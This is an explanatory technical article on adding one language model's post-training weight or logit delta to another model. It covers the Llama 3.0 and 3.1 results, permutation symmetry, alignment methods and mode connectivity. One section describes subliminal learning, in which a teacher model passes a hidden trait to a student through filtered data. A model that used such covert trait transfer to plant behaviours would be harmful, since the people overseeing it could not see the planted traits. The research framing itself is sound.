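# When post-training weight and logit differences transfer between language models, and what that shows about alignment

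## What a post-training delta is and when its transfer counts as a success

A post-training delta is the difference between a language model's weights or logits before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Researchers can add one model's delta to another model, which will often then behave as an assistant without being trained to. Most work on this technique aims to avoid the expense of training an assistant, since adding a delta takes very little compute. The technique also matters for AI alignment because it bears on how deeply training a model to be helpful and harmless changes it.

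### Weights, logits and the two phases of training

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it fits as the next token. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities, a program picks a token and appends it to the text, and the network runs again. The logits depend on the network's weights (or parameters), the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs at each layer. A small model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of all of them at one moment. The developer of an open-weight model publishes a checkpoint, which anyone may download and do arithmetic on.

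Developers train language models in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. Preference optimization may follow, raising the probability of answers that a judge preferred. Reinforcement learning may come next, with an automatic check or reward model scoring the model's own answers. The finished model often has "Instruct" or "Chat" in its name. The developers of a few model families also publish intermediate checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists four checkpoints for OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI: the base model, and one each after supervised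 fine-tuning, preference optimization and a last stage of reinforcement learning.

With both ends of the process on disk, the change is a matter of subtraction. Let B stand for the weights of a base model and P for the weights of the post-trained model that came out of it. The weight delta is

τ = P − B

and the subtraction goes number by number. If some particular weight is 0.412 in the base model and 0.409 after post-training, the delta has −0.003 at that position. Very little stays exactly as it was: between the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) found not one identical array of weights among 291. To transfer the delta, one adds it to a different base model with weights T:

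new model = T + τ

B and P are the source pair, and T is the target. The delta τ is P − B, and adding it to T gives the new model. If a weight is 0.412 in B, 0.409 in P and 0.417 in T, it becomes 0.414 in the new model. The operation needs no training data or training run, but the weights must match position by position, so the models must have the same architecture and array shapes. Adding τ to B gives P by definition, so transfer is tested only when T is a base model other than B.

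The logit delta is another way to express the same change. It is the difference between the scores that the post-trained model and its base model give to each possible next token. One adds it to the target's scores at every step of generation, without changing the target's weights.

### From task vectors to chat vectors

The weight delta goes back to *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022). They fine-tuned a pretrained model on one task, subtracted the pretrained weights, and called the result a task vector. Unlike the sum above, their formula multiplies the vector by a factor λ before adding it, and they chose λ by testing on held-out data. When they added the vectors of two image-classification tasks to one model, it kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialized models. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the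 resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model's fit to ordinary text hardly worsened. A random vector of the same size changed neither toxicity nor fit, so the direction of the change matters.

In most of these experiments, the vectors were applied to the same model they came from. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) added one to a model that had been pretrained further. They wanted a chat model in Traditional Chinese without repeating reinforcement learning from human feedback in that language. So they continued pretraining LLaMA 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then added the difference between LLaMA 2's chat and base weights. The resulting model answered in Chinese and also declined inappropriate requests in Chinese.

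GPT-4 graded the answers to 80 questions on a scale of ten. The model with the chat vector scored 7.03, against 6.13 for the same continued model fine-tuned conventionally on some 80,000 Chinese prompts and responses. On a separate test of toxic language, where lower is better, the continued model scored 0.16, the fine-tuned one 0.09 and the one with the chat vector 0.07. But with another continued model, Chinese-LLaMA 13B, fine-tuning did better than the chat vector, with 7.58 against 7.07.

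Later papers use many names for the weight delta. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) calls it an "instruction residual". Fleshman and Van Durme treated it as a detachable adapter that can be applied at partial strength, and *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) took up that idea with strengths between zero and one. The terms "diff vector" and "ParamΔ" come from the two papers whose results are discussed next. In *GIFT*, Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026) use "alignment vectors" and "instruction offsets" when they review this line of work. More recently, *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) adds the delta of Qwen2.5-7B to Dream-7B, a model that originates from the Qwen2.5 base but generates text by diffusion instead of strictly from left to right.

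### The gap recovered

That a model "follows instructions" after the addition is a loose verdict, and a score on a benchmark is not much better without something to compare it with. The natural comparison is with what the target's own post-training achieves. The gap recovered is the target's gain from the delta divided by its gain from its own post-training:

gap recovered = (score with delta − base score) / (score after own post-training − base score)

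A score of 0% means that the delta had no effect, and 100% means that it had as much effect as post-training the target model directly. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), which works with logit deltas, already reported its results this way, as the share of the gap between the base model and the official chat model that the method closed.

*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) gives the best worked case for weights. Meta released Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1 a few months apart in 2024, each as a base and an instruct model. Lin and colleagues added the delta of Llama 3.0 8B to the base model of Llama 3.1 8B, without further training. They tested the result on ten benchmarks, seven of which appear below. The scores come from the paper, and the gains and percentages are calculated from them.

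| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 base | Base + 3.0 delta | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Gap recovered | Gain the delta gave Llama 3.1 | Gain it had given Llama 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 106% | +46.9 | +42.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 34% | +10.6 | +11.5 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 78% | +23.2 | +25.5 |
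| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 114% | +10.7 | +9.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 | −28% | −1.7 | −1.8 |
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 29.9 | 55.5 | 61.0 | 82% | +25.6 | +25.6 |
| BigCodeBench (longer programs) | 5.4 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 49% | +4.7 | +0.7 |

A delta carries the effect of the post-training that produced it, including its faults, and not the effect that the target's own post-training would have had. On IFEval, the transfer from Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1 is a complete success and even passes the official instruct model. On MATH it recovers only a third of the gap, although most of the delta's effect transferred. Post-training had raised Llama 3.0 8B by 11.5 points, to 28.8, and the same delta raised Llama 3.1 by 10.6. The rest of the gap remains because Llama 3.1's own post-training taught more mathematics. Losses transfer too. Post-training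 had lowered Llama 3.0's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 1.8 points, and the delta lowered Llama 3.1's by 1.7.

The gap recovered therefore mixes two quantities, the loss in transfer and the difference in quality between two post-training recipes. The experiment in the opposite direction separates them. When Lin and colleagues added the Llama 3.1 delta to the Llama 3.0 base, its MATH score rose from 17.3 to 44.7. Llama 3.0's own instruct model scores 28.8, so the gap recovered is 238%, which makes no sense as a measure of how complete the transfer was. The same delta adds 31.0 points to Llama 3.1's own base, so the 27.4-point gain on Llama 3.0 means that about an eighth of its effect was lost in transfer.

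Transfer in that direction worked less well on GPQA. The Llama 3.1 delta raised its own base model's score by 9.4 points but Llama 3.0's by only 3.6. Some of the gain was lost, and the cause cannot be determined from the benchmark scores alone. On MMLU the ratio is not meaningful because Llama 3.0's own post-training lowered its score, which makes the denominator negative.

A fairer denominator would use the target after the same post-training as the source. That is rarely available for released models, and Lin and colleagues built it only in a separate experiment, on checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B. The scoring also has to be the same throughout. Llama 3.0 8B base scores 34.5 on IFEval in the main comparison but 30.3 in an appendix, probably because the grading rules differ (one averages a strict and a lenient criterion, the other uses only the lenient one). The paper subtracts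 the 34.5 from a transferred score of 82.6 that comes from the appendix, and so reports a gain of 48.1 when the like-for-like gain is 52.3. The four-point difference doesn't affect the argument, but a ratio of two differences is sensitive to such errors, especially when the gap is small. On MBPP+, another programming test, Llama 3.1's own post-training adds just 2.9 points, so a transfer that scored 1.8 points above the instruct model counts as recovering 162% of the gap.

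The appendix reports results for Tülu 3, a post-training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI applied to Llama 3.1 8B, publishing the model from each stage. Lin and colleagues added the delta of each stage to Llama 3.0 8B. The sum scored 71.8 on GSM8K after supervised fine-tuning alone, 81.1 with preference optimization, and 85.1 with the reinforcement-learning stage. The Tülu models themselves scored 76.2, 84.1 and 87.9. So the transfer works for a recipe other than Meta's, and on this benchmark the effects of the later stages transfer along with those of supervised fine-tuning.

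The same paper also reports a gain that did not transfer. In this experiment, both the source and the target were already instruct models, and each delta came from further fine-tuning in a single language. On translated versions of MMLU, the Turkish delta raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 27.7 to 43.2, matching the fine-tuned Llama 3.0 it came from. The Malagasy delta added 4.7 points. For Sinhala, fine-tuning had raised Llama 3.0 from 23.3 to 29.0, but Llama 3.1 Instruct already scored 33.0, and adding the delta lowered it to 32.3. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the target already being ahead of the source, which seems right, since a delta adds little to a model that can already do what the delta would have taught it.

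### The same transfer at 70 billion parameters

Cao, Wu and colleagues at Meta (2025) independently ran the same transfer in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, from Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They report that the resulting 70B model reaches about 95% of the performance of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The averages over their twelve benchmarks, 75.9 for the resulting model and 80.1 for the Instruct model, match that figure.

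But 95% is a ratio of scores rather than the share of the gap recovered, so it includes what the base model could already do. On the eleven benchmarks for which Cao and colleagues give a base score, the Llama 3.1 70B base model averages 42.4 and the instruct model 80.3, so a method that changed nothing would get 53% on their scale. Measured from the base model's score, the delta recovers 88% of the gap at 70B, which is still a strong result.

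Even the 88% probably overstates the method's success a little. The 70B base model scores 1.3 on GSM8K, while the 8B base model scores 50.0. The larger model's answers were probably in a form that the grader did not accept, since it is unlikely to be worse at school arithmetic. If so, a good part of the 91 points that the delta "recovers" on GSM8K comes from getting the model to answer in the expected form.

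The sum falls short of the official model where the results of Lin and colleagues would predict. On MATH, the 70B sum scores 49.8, close to the 50.0 of its source, Llama 3.0 70B Instruct, and well below the 66.2 of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. At 8B, the sum scores 28.9 on MATH, the source 27.6 and the official model 49.7. The widest gap at 8B is on API-Bank, which tests whether a model can call external software tools. The sum scores 51.9 there, the source 48.9 and Llama 3.1 Instruct 82.1. At 70B, where Llama 3.0's post-training had taught the skill much better, the source scores 85.2, the sum 82.9 and the official model 90.0. Cao and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1's fuller post-training may account for the remaining 5%.

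They also turned this pattern into a rule, which predicts the score of the sum by adding the source's gain from post-training to the target's base score. Across more than 500 measurements at each model size, the rule explained over 99% of the variation in the actual scores, which came to about 98% of the predicted ones. The 99% is less impressive than it sounds, because benchmark scores run from near zero to above 90, and any rule that gets the rough difficulty of each test right will explain most of that spread. Individual cases are more informative. For the Llama 3.0 delta on Llama 3.1 8B, the scores of Lin and colleagues give a prediction of 30.8 on MATH, and the measured value is 29.9. The rule misses by nearly six points on GPQA (31.7 predicted, 25.9 measured) and by more than six on Sinhala. It gives a good first guess for closely related models, but when it is wrong it tends to predict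 too high a score.

A more specialized delta behaved similarly. Cao and colleagues computed the delta of a Llama 3.0 8B model that outside developers had fine-tuned on medicine, and added it to the Llama 3.1 8B base. The resulting model scored 89.4 on clinical knowledge, against 94.3 for the medical model and 75.1 for the ordinary Llama 3.0 Instruct. On IFEval it scored 75.4 against the medical model's 52.3, and this time the gain came with the newer base, not from the delta.

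The exact size of the added delta did not matter much in Cao and colleagues' tests. They multiplied the Llama 3.0 delta by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, and the scores formed a broad plateau, in most cases highest near 1. A sum that worked only at one precise setting would look more like luck. The size matters more for some pairs of models. When Huang and colleagues halved the chat vector on Chinese-LLaMA, the grade fell from 7.07 to 4.61.

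Llama 3.0 and 3.1 are closely related models from one developer, and Huang's Chinese models were made by further pretraining the same base model that the chat vector came from. The successes so far therefore show little about how much a target can differ from the source before adding the delta stops working. They also show little about which similarities matter, whether common descent, the shape of the loss between the two sets of weights, the amount of further pretraining, or only the architecture and tokenizer.

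People also infer from the successes that post-training is a thin, separate layer that can be moved between models, since a fixed list of numbers computed on one model can turn another into an assistant. That would worry anyone who relies on post-training to make a model safe. What must hold between the source pair and the target for the addition to work, and does its success show that post-training is such a layer?

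## Why both models must descend from the same pretrained weights

A weight delta is added position by position, so it can have the intended effect only if each position has the same function in both models. Matching array shapes make the addition possible but don't guarantee that the functions match. Positions keep their functions when one model continues the other's training or both continue training from a common checkpoint.

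### Swapping two units

A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units is enough to show the problem. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network's output is a weighted sum of the two hidden units' outputs.

In network A, unit 1 reads only x₁ and has an output weight of 3, while unit 2 reads only x₂ and has an output weight of 5. For positive inputs, A computes 3x₁ + 5x₂. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so it computes the same function. Suppose fine-tuning makes A respond more strongly to x₁ by raising unit 1's output weight from 3 to 4. The delta for the output weights is then (+1, 0).

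| Network | Output weights of units 1 and 2 | Function for positive inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 5) | 3x₁ + 5x₂ |
| A + delta | (4, 5) | 4x₁ + 5x₂ |
| B | (5, 3) | 3x₁ + 5x₂ |
| B + delta | (6, 3) | 3x₁ + 6x₂ |
| B + delta with its entries swapped | (5, 4) | 4x₁ + 5x₂ |

In B, the delta strengthens the response to x₂, which should have stayed the same, and leaves the response to x₁ unchanged. Swapping the delta's two entries before adding it gives the right result, but this requires knowing which unit of B corresponds to which unit of A.

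The same holds for a layer of any width, as Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, set out. Let a layer compute σ(Wx + b), where σ acts on each unit separately, and let the next layer multiply the result by V. Let Q be a permutation matrix, which reorders the units. Replace W by QW, b by Qb and V by VQᵀ. The output is then

VQᵀσ(QWx + Qb) = VQᵀQσ(Wx + b) = Vσ(Wx + b)

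because σ commutes with reordering and QᵀQ is the identity. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! such orderings, a number with 2,568 digits, and all of them compute the same function. Which one a model ends up with depends on accidents, chiefly the random weights from which pretraining starts. Two models that start from different random weights will almost certainly differ in their ordering, even with the same architecture and the same training text. A model that continues another's training inherits the ordering.

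Real models differ by more than a reshuffling, since a feature that one model concentrates in a single unit may be spread over hundreds in another. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, give a more general account, starting from how a delta comes about. In plain gradient descent, each training step changes a layer's weight matrix by the product of two vectors: the activations x entering the layer, and the gradient g of the loss with respect to the layer's output. With learning rate η, the delta is the sum over all steps t:

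τ = −Σ ηₜ gₜᵀxₜ

Each entry of τ therefore ties one output coordinate of the source model to one of its input coordinates. Practical optimizers rescale the steps, but the entries still refer to the source's coordinates. Son and colleagues compared two image models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. Images that were close together in one model tended to be close together in the other, yet the two models' activation vectors for a given image had almost no similarity when compared number by number. Applying the best-fitting rotation raised the similarity substantially, so the models had learned a similar geometry in different coordinates.

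Fine-tuning can thus change two models' behavior in similar ways even if their weights don't share coordinates. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) fine-tuned six vision-language models, which score how well an image matches a text, on eight tasks each. They measured how fine-tuning changed the scores for a fixed set of images and texts. The changes from one task in two different models had an average cosine similarity of 0.47, against 0.23 for different tasks in the same model (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions). The weight changes could not be compared because the models had different architectures. Park and Cho also solved for an edit to a target model's last layer that would reproduce another model's score changes. This edit gave 74 to 80 percent of the gain that the target's own score changes would have given. The effect of fine-tuning can therefore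 transfer between unrelated models as a change in outputs, although the weight changes themselves have no common meaning.

### Weight distances and the ancestry of Llama 3.1

Weight differences can show whether two models descend from the same pretrained weights. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) examined these differences in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* because closely related models compress well against each other. They subtracted the Llama 3.1 8B base model from three models that other developers had fine-tuned from it, and the differences formed a narrow bell curve around zero. They then subtracted the same base from three models of the Mistral 7B v0.3 family, whose architecture is nearly identical apart from the embedding and output layers. These differences were spread far more widely and had no such structure. The many other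 pairs they tried followed the same pattern.

Another measure, bit distance, is the average number of bits in which two models' stored values differ at the same position. Most large models store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the rough size, and seven for the finer digits. Pairs from different families have a bit distance above six. Linking models whose distance fell below a threshold sorted 311 models into clusters that largely matched their families. A threshold of four classified pairs as related or unrelated with 93.5% accuracy.

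Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are the most important pair here because the transfers by Lin and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues run between them. Wang and colleagues report a bit distance of around 4 between the two models. If the seven finer bits of each weight were entirely random and all other bits matched, the distance would be 3.5. A distance near 4 is therefore consistent with most weights in Llama 3.1 having the same sign and rough size as the weight at the same position in Llama 3, but different fine digits. Two models that started from separate random weights would disagree on the sign about half the time, and often on the exponent too.

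This is good evidence that the two models share a lineage, but it is indirect, and Wang and colleagues class the pair as "closely related but cross-family". We also can't tell from the distance whether Meta continued pretraining from the finished Llama 3 base, started both models from an earlier checkpoint or, less probably, began a fresh run from the same random starting weights. The success of the transfer can't be used as further evidence of shared lineage, because the argument that a delta would hardly work so well between unrelated models assumes the rule that the Llama results are supposed to illustrate.

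### Adding a delta across separate pretraining runs

No one seems to have published the clearest test of the rule, which would add a chat model's raw delta to an independently pretrained language model of the same shape. For chat models, the case for shared lineage therefore rests on the permutation argument, the weight distances, and direct tests on other kinds of model.

Most of those tests use CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies an image by picking the best-matching caption. Son and colleagues took a CLIP model pretrained on one image collection, Datacomp-XL, and computed its delta for each of eight classification tasks. They added each delta to a target model with the same architecture but trained on a different collection, LAION-2B. The target's average accuracy was 62.2% without a delta, 54.2% with one, and 92.9% when fine-tuned directly. Adding the deltas therefore recovered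 −26% of the gap between the original and fine-tuned target. Accuracy fell from 50.1% to 20.3% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and rose only on handwritten digits.

Rinaldi and colleagues found the same with another pair of CLIP models. Adding the raw delta for SVHN, a house-number recognition task, lowered the target's accuracy by 22.0 points on SVHN and by 16.5 points on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. So adding a delta to the wrong model can also damage abilities unrelated to the fine-tuning task. With the text encoders of two CLIP models, raw addition lowered accuracy on three of four language tasks and raised it by 0.2 points on the fourth. This is the closest thing to a test of raw addition in language models, though these encoders are small and don't generate text.

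### Matching the units first

If the only obstacle is that the units are in a different order, one could match the units and reorder the delta before adding it. Git Re-Basin (Ainsworth et al., 2023) finds such a matching for whole models. Rinaldi and colleagues describe it as pairing each unit in one model with the unit in the other whose incoming and outgoing weights are most similar. Reordering one layer changes the next layer's input, so the layers can't be matched independently, and finding the best ordering for all of them at once is computationally intractable. Git Re-Basin therefore solves one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats until the orderings stop changing.

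Transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, make this harder because their attention layers have several parallel heads, and careless matching mixes units from different heads. TransFusion, the method of Rinaldi and colleagues, first pairs up the heads using a measure that doesn't depend on the order of units, then matches units within each pair. Rearranging the delta this way turned a 22.0-point drop on SVHN into a 3.6-point gain, and a 7.6-point drop on satellite images into a 5.0-point gain. Performance on the unrelated images fell by at most half a point. But the target started below 50% on both tasks, while the source model had scored above 95% after fine-tuning, so the matching removed the harm but recovered only a little of the benefit.

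Later methods use a few labeled examples of the task. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2025) introduces GradFix, which uses these examples to compute the direction in which training the target would first move each weight. It then deletes every entry of the delta that points the other way, without moving any entry to a new position. The paper proves that a small enough step lowers the target's loss, but this would also hold for a random delta because the proof does not depend on where the delta came from. Part of GradFix's gain may therefore come from the labeled examples.

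BiCo, the method of Son and colleagues, takes on the coordinates directly. It runs the same examples through both models and finds one rotation that best maps the source's input activations onto the target's, and another that does the same for the output gradients. It then applies both to the delta:

new delta = R_outᵀ τ R_in

The table gives their comparison on the pair of CLIP models described above, with five labeled examples per class for GradFix and BiCo. The last column is calculated from the scores.

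| What happens to the target | Average accuracy on eight tasks | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.2 | 0% |
| Raw delta | 54.2 | −26% |
| Delta with units matched (TransFusion) | 63.7 | 5% |
| Delta filtered by gradient sign (GradFix) | 70.8 | 28% |
| Delta rotated on both sides (BiCo) | 80.0 | 58% |
| Direct fine-tuning | 92.9 | 100% |

The input and output rotations have to be applied together. In a separate comparison with 100 examples, rotating only the input side gave 61.2%, worse than leaving the target unchanged. Rotating only the output side gave 70.5%, and rotating both gave 79.7%. This is expected if each entry of a delta links an input coordinate to an output coordinate. The result also suggests that permutation is too narrow a description of how two pretrained models differ, because rotations, unlike permutations, can blend units. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors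 via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) also rotates deltas between separately pretrained vision models, and finds that a delta covering all the weights transfers worse than one confined to selected layers.

The evidence for language models is thinner. Son and colleagues moved deltas from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large and tested whether a simple classifier could read the answers to five language tasks from the model's internal activations. With 200 examples, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 76.1%, compared with 86.8% for a T5-Large fine-tuned on all the data. GradFix's language experiment uses T5 v1.1 as the source and FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned T5, as the target. These two may well share a lineage, so the pair is a poor test of transfer between unrelated models.

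*Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing transfer between current chat models. It tests transferring LoRA adapters, weight deltas stored as the product of two thin matrices, between instruction-tuned models of the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. The method aligns the main directions of the two models' weight matrices and needs no data. The paper describes the results as comparable to training an adapter on the target, but that training itself improved accuracy little. Over the sixteen combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose by an average of 0.67% of its starting value with transferred adapters and 1.32% with adapters trained on the target. (The paper's text gives 0.85% and 0.98%, which don't match its table.) Twelve of the sixteen transferred scores changed by 0.3% or less. Training helped most on the commonsense test HellaSwag with Llama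 3.2 3B, where it raised accuracy from 56.6% to 60.9%, while the transferred adapter reached 56.7%. The results would look much the same if the alignment had shrunk the delta to almost nothing.

### The same dependence in training data

A parallel result comes from subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's seemingly unrelated output. Cloud and colleagues (preprint 2025, published in *Nature* in 2026) gave a teacher a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the animal and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student came to prefer the animal too, but not when teacher and student came from independent initializations. "Initialization" here means the weights from which fine-tuning starts, so two language models share one when they are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

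Their theoretical argument explains why a shared start should matter, and a simplified version takes only a few lines. Let the teacher have weights B + τ and the student weights B. For a small τ, the teacher's outputs on any input differ from the student's by about Jτ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at B. Training the student to match the teacher's outputs, with a squared-error loss and learning rate η, changes its weights in one small step by

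Δ = ηJᵀJτ

The dot product of this step with τ is η‖Jτ‖², which is never negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher or, at worst, not at all, whether the inputs are number sequences or anything else. If the student starts from other weights, its derivatives are unrelated to J, and the dot product can have either sign. This argument covers one small step on the teacher's exact outputs. It does not determine how much of a trait will transfer after thousands of steps on sampled text, or rule out transfer by another route.

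Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found such a route. They worked with small base models of the Pythia and OLMo families, using versions that differ in only one respect: the random starting weights, the order of the pretraining data, or the text itself. The released Pythia variants that should have had different starting weights turned out to share them, so Tang and colleagues retrained two of their own. They fine-tuned a teacher to favor an animal, trained students on its filtered number sequences, and measured the probability each student gave the animal's name. Control students trained on numbers from the unmodified base model. The table gives the share of students that beat every control, and the median gain among those students.

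| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same random start, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
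| OLMo: different random start, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia to OLMo or the reverse | 14% | 2.5 |

Subliminal learning therefore does not strictly require a shared initialization. Even in the Pythia runs where both properties differed, 5,010 students beat every control, while chance alone would seldom produce more than 586. The effect is still much stronger when teacher and student share a pretrained model. Sharing only the random starting weights preserves a small part of it, and in OLMo doing so helps less than sharing the training text. The effect depends mostly on shared trained weights, as delta transfer does.

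In the cross-model experiments, the student computes its weight changes from its own gradients, so the changes are always in its own coordinates. These experiments therefore don't show that a delta could be added without a shared lineage. The student receives only data from the teacher, and Tang and colleagues showed that fairly crude features of that data can carry the trait. They replaced the numbers in a base model's sequences with random draws that matched only how often the biased teacher put each number first. In Pythia, where teacher and student shared a pretrained model, these sequences kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect. In OLMo they kept 5 to 36 percent.

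The advantage of a shared pretrained model disappeared when the student learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of from sampled numbers. Every student then gave the preferred animal a higher probability than its control did, and pairs with the same pretrained model had no consistent lead. The preference also transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Learning from probabilities did require the two models' vocabularies to match at least partly. Most of the detailed experiments, however, use a model with only 160 million weights, and the traits are harmless preferences, mainly for animals. In Pythia, the strongest cross-model effects from number sequences often appeared only after enough training to harm the student's general language ability.

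## Linear mode connectivity and why it is not quite the condition needed

If two models share a lineage, each position in a delta has the same function in both. Adding the delta may still affect them differently, because a network's outputs aren't linear in its weights. Researchers often explain why weight arithmetic works by appealing to linear mode connectivity, the property that loss stays low along the straight line between two sets of weights. This property is related to transfer and easy to test, but transfer reaches a point that isn't on that line.

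### The loss barrier

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of two models with the same architecture. For any α between 0 and 1, (1−α)θ₁ + αθ₂ is a model on the straight line between them. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on that line exceeds the weighted average of the two end losses:

barrier = max over α of [ L((1−α)θ₁ + αθ₂) − (1−α)L(θ₁) − αL(θ₂) ]

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses this definition and also requires the two end losses to be similar. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) instead subtracts the plain mean of the two end losses. The two definitions give the same barrier when the end losses are equal. But if the end losses are 2.0 and 3.0 and the loss rises linearly between them, the barrier is 0 by the first definition and 0.5 by the second. A base model and its post-trained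 version usually have different losses on the same text, so the weighted average suits them better.

Two groups found in 2018 that low-loss curves connect independently trained networks, although the loss usually rises steeply on the straight line between them. Frankle and colleagues (2020) found a case in which the loss stays low along the straight line too. They trained a network for a short time, copied it, and continued training the copies with different data orders and augmentations. According to *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026), they used the rise in loss between the copies, called the barrier, to measure how sensitive training was to this randomness. The barrier disappeared when the shared training was long enough. Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) then observed linear connectivity in pretrained vision models. *Mode Connectivity Beyond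 Classifiers* (2026) notes that independently trained networks can also become linearly connected once their units are matched.

Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) applied the test to language models in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned two copies of T5-Base on the same task and evaluated 24 models on the straight line between their weights. Copies were well connected when they differed only in the order of the training data, or when they were trained on separate halves of MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Performance dropped sharply between two adapters, small trainable modules inserted into a frozen model, when they started from different random values, though a curved path avoided the drop. Connectivity appeared early in the pretraining of a RoBERTa model, and further pretraining gradually brought the regions of weights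 that perform well on different tasks closer together.

### Four corners of a parallelogram

These experiments all test whether a mixture of two finished models works. Transfer produces a different kind of model. Let δ = T − B be the difference between the target's and the source's base weights. The four models involved are then

B, P = B + τ, T = B + δ, and T + τ = B + δ + τ

The models B, P, T and T + τ are the corners of a parallelogram. If a is the share of τ that a model contains and b is its share of δ, then in coordinates (a, b), B is at (0, 0), P is at (1, 0), T is at (0, 1) and the transferred model T + τ is at (1, 1). On the line between P and T, the two shares add up to 1, so the midpoint contains half of each change, while the transferred model contains all of both. The transferred model is not on any of the lines joining the other three models, so low loss along those lines doesn't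 determine its loss.

A small example shows how far the two properties can come apart. Suppose the loss on some task is (a + b − 1)².

| Model | Share of τ (a) | Share of δ (b) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source base, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Source post-trained, P | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Target base, T | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Midpoint between P and T | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Transferred model, T + τ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

None of the three lines has a barrier, and the loss is zero all the way from P to T. But the delta that lowers the source's loss from 1 to 0 raises the target's from 0 to 1. The target's further pretraining had already made the same correction as post-training, so adding the delta overshoots.

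Transfer can also occur without linear mode connectivity. Suppose the loss is g(a) + h(b). Adding the delta then changes the loss by g(1) − g(0), whatever the value of b, so the transfer is exact. But g can have a high peak between 0 and 1, which puts a barrier between B and P. Connectivity is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for transfer.

### The interaction term

What transfer does require follows from a second-order expansion. Let f be any smooth output of the network, such as its loss on a text or the logit of one token. For a small change v in the weights,

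f(B + v) ≈ f(B) + gᵀv + ½vᵀHv

Here g is the vector of first derivatives of f at B and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. Setting v to τ, to δ and to δ + τ, and subtracting, gives

f(T + τ) − f(T) ≈ [f(P) − f(B)] + δᵀHτ

The left side is the delta's effect on the target, and the bracket is its effect on the source. Terms that involve only δ cancel, and those that involve only τ are the same for both models, which leaves the interaction term δᵀHτ. In the example above, every entry of H is 2, so the interaction term is 2, which is the difference between an effect of −1 on the source and +1 on the target. Transfer works when this term is small compared with the delta's effect on the source. For changes too large for the expansion, averaging δᵀHτ over the whole parallelogram instead of taking H at B makes the equation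 exact.

The term is small if δ or τ is small, or if changing the weights by one doesn't alter the effect of changing them by the other. Its size is at most the largest curvature (the largest absolute eigenvalue of H) times the lengths of δ and τ, so this limit doubles for a target that has moved twice as far from the source base. The actual size also depends on the direction of δ.

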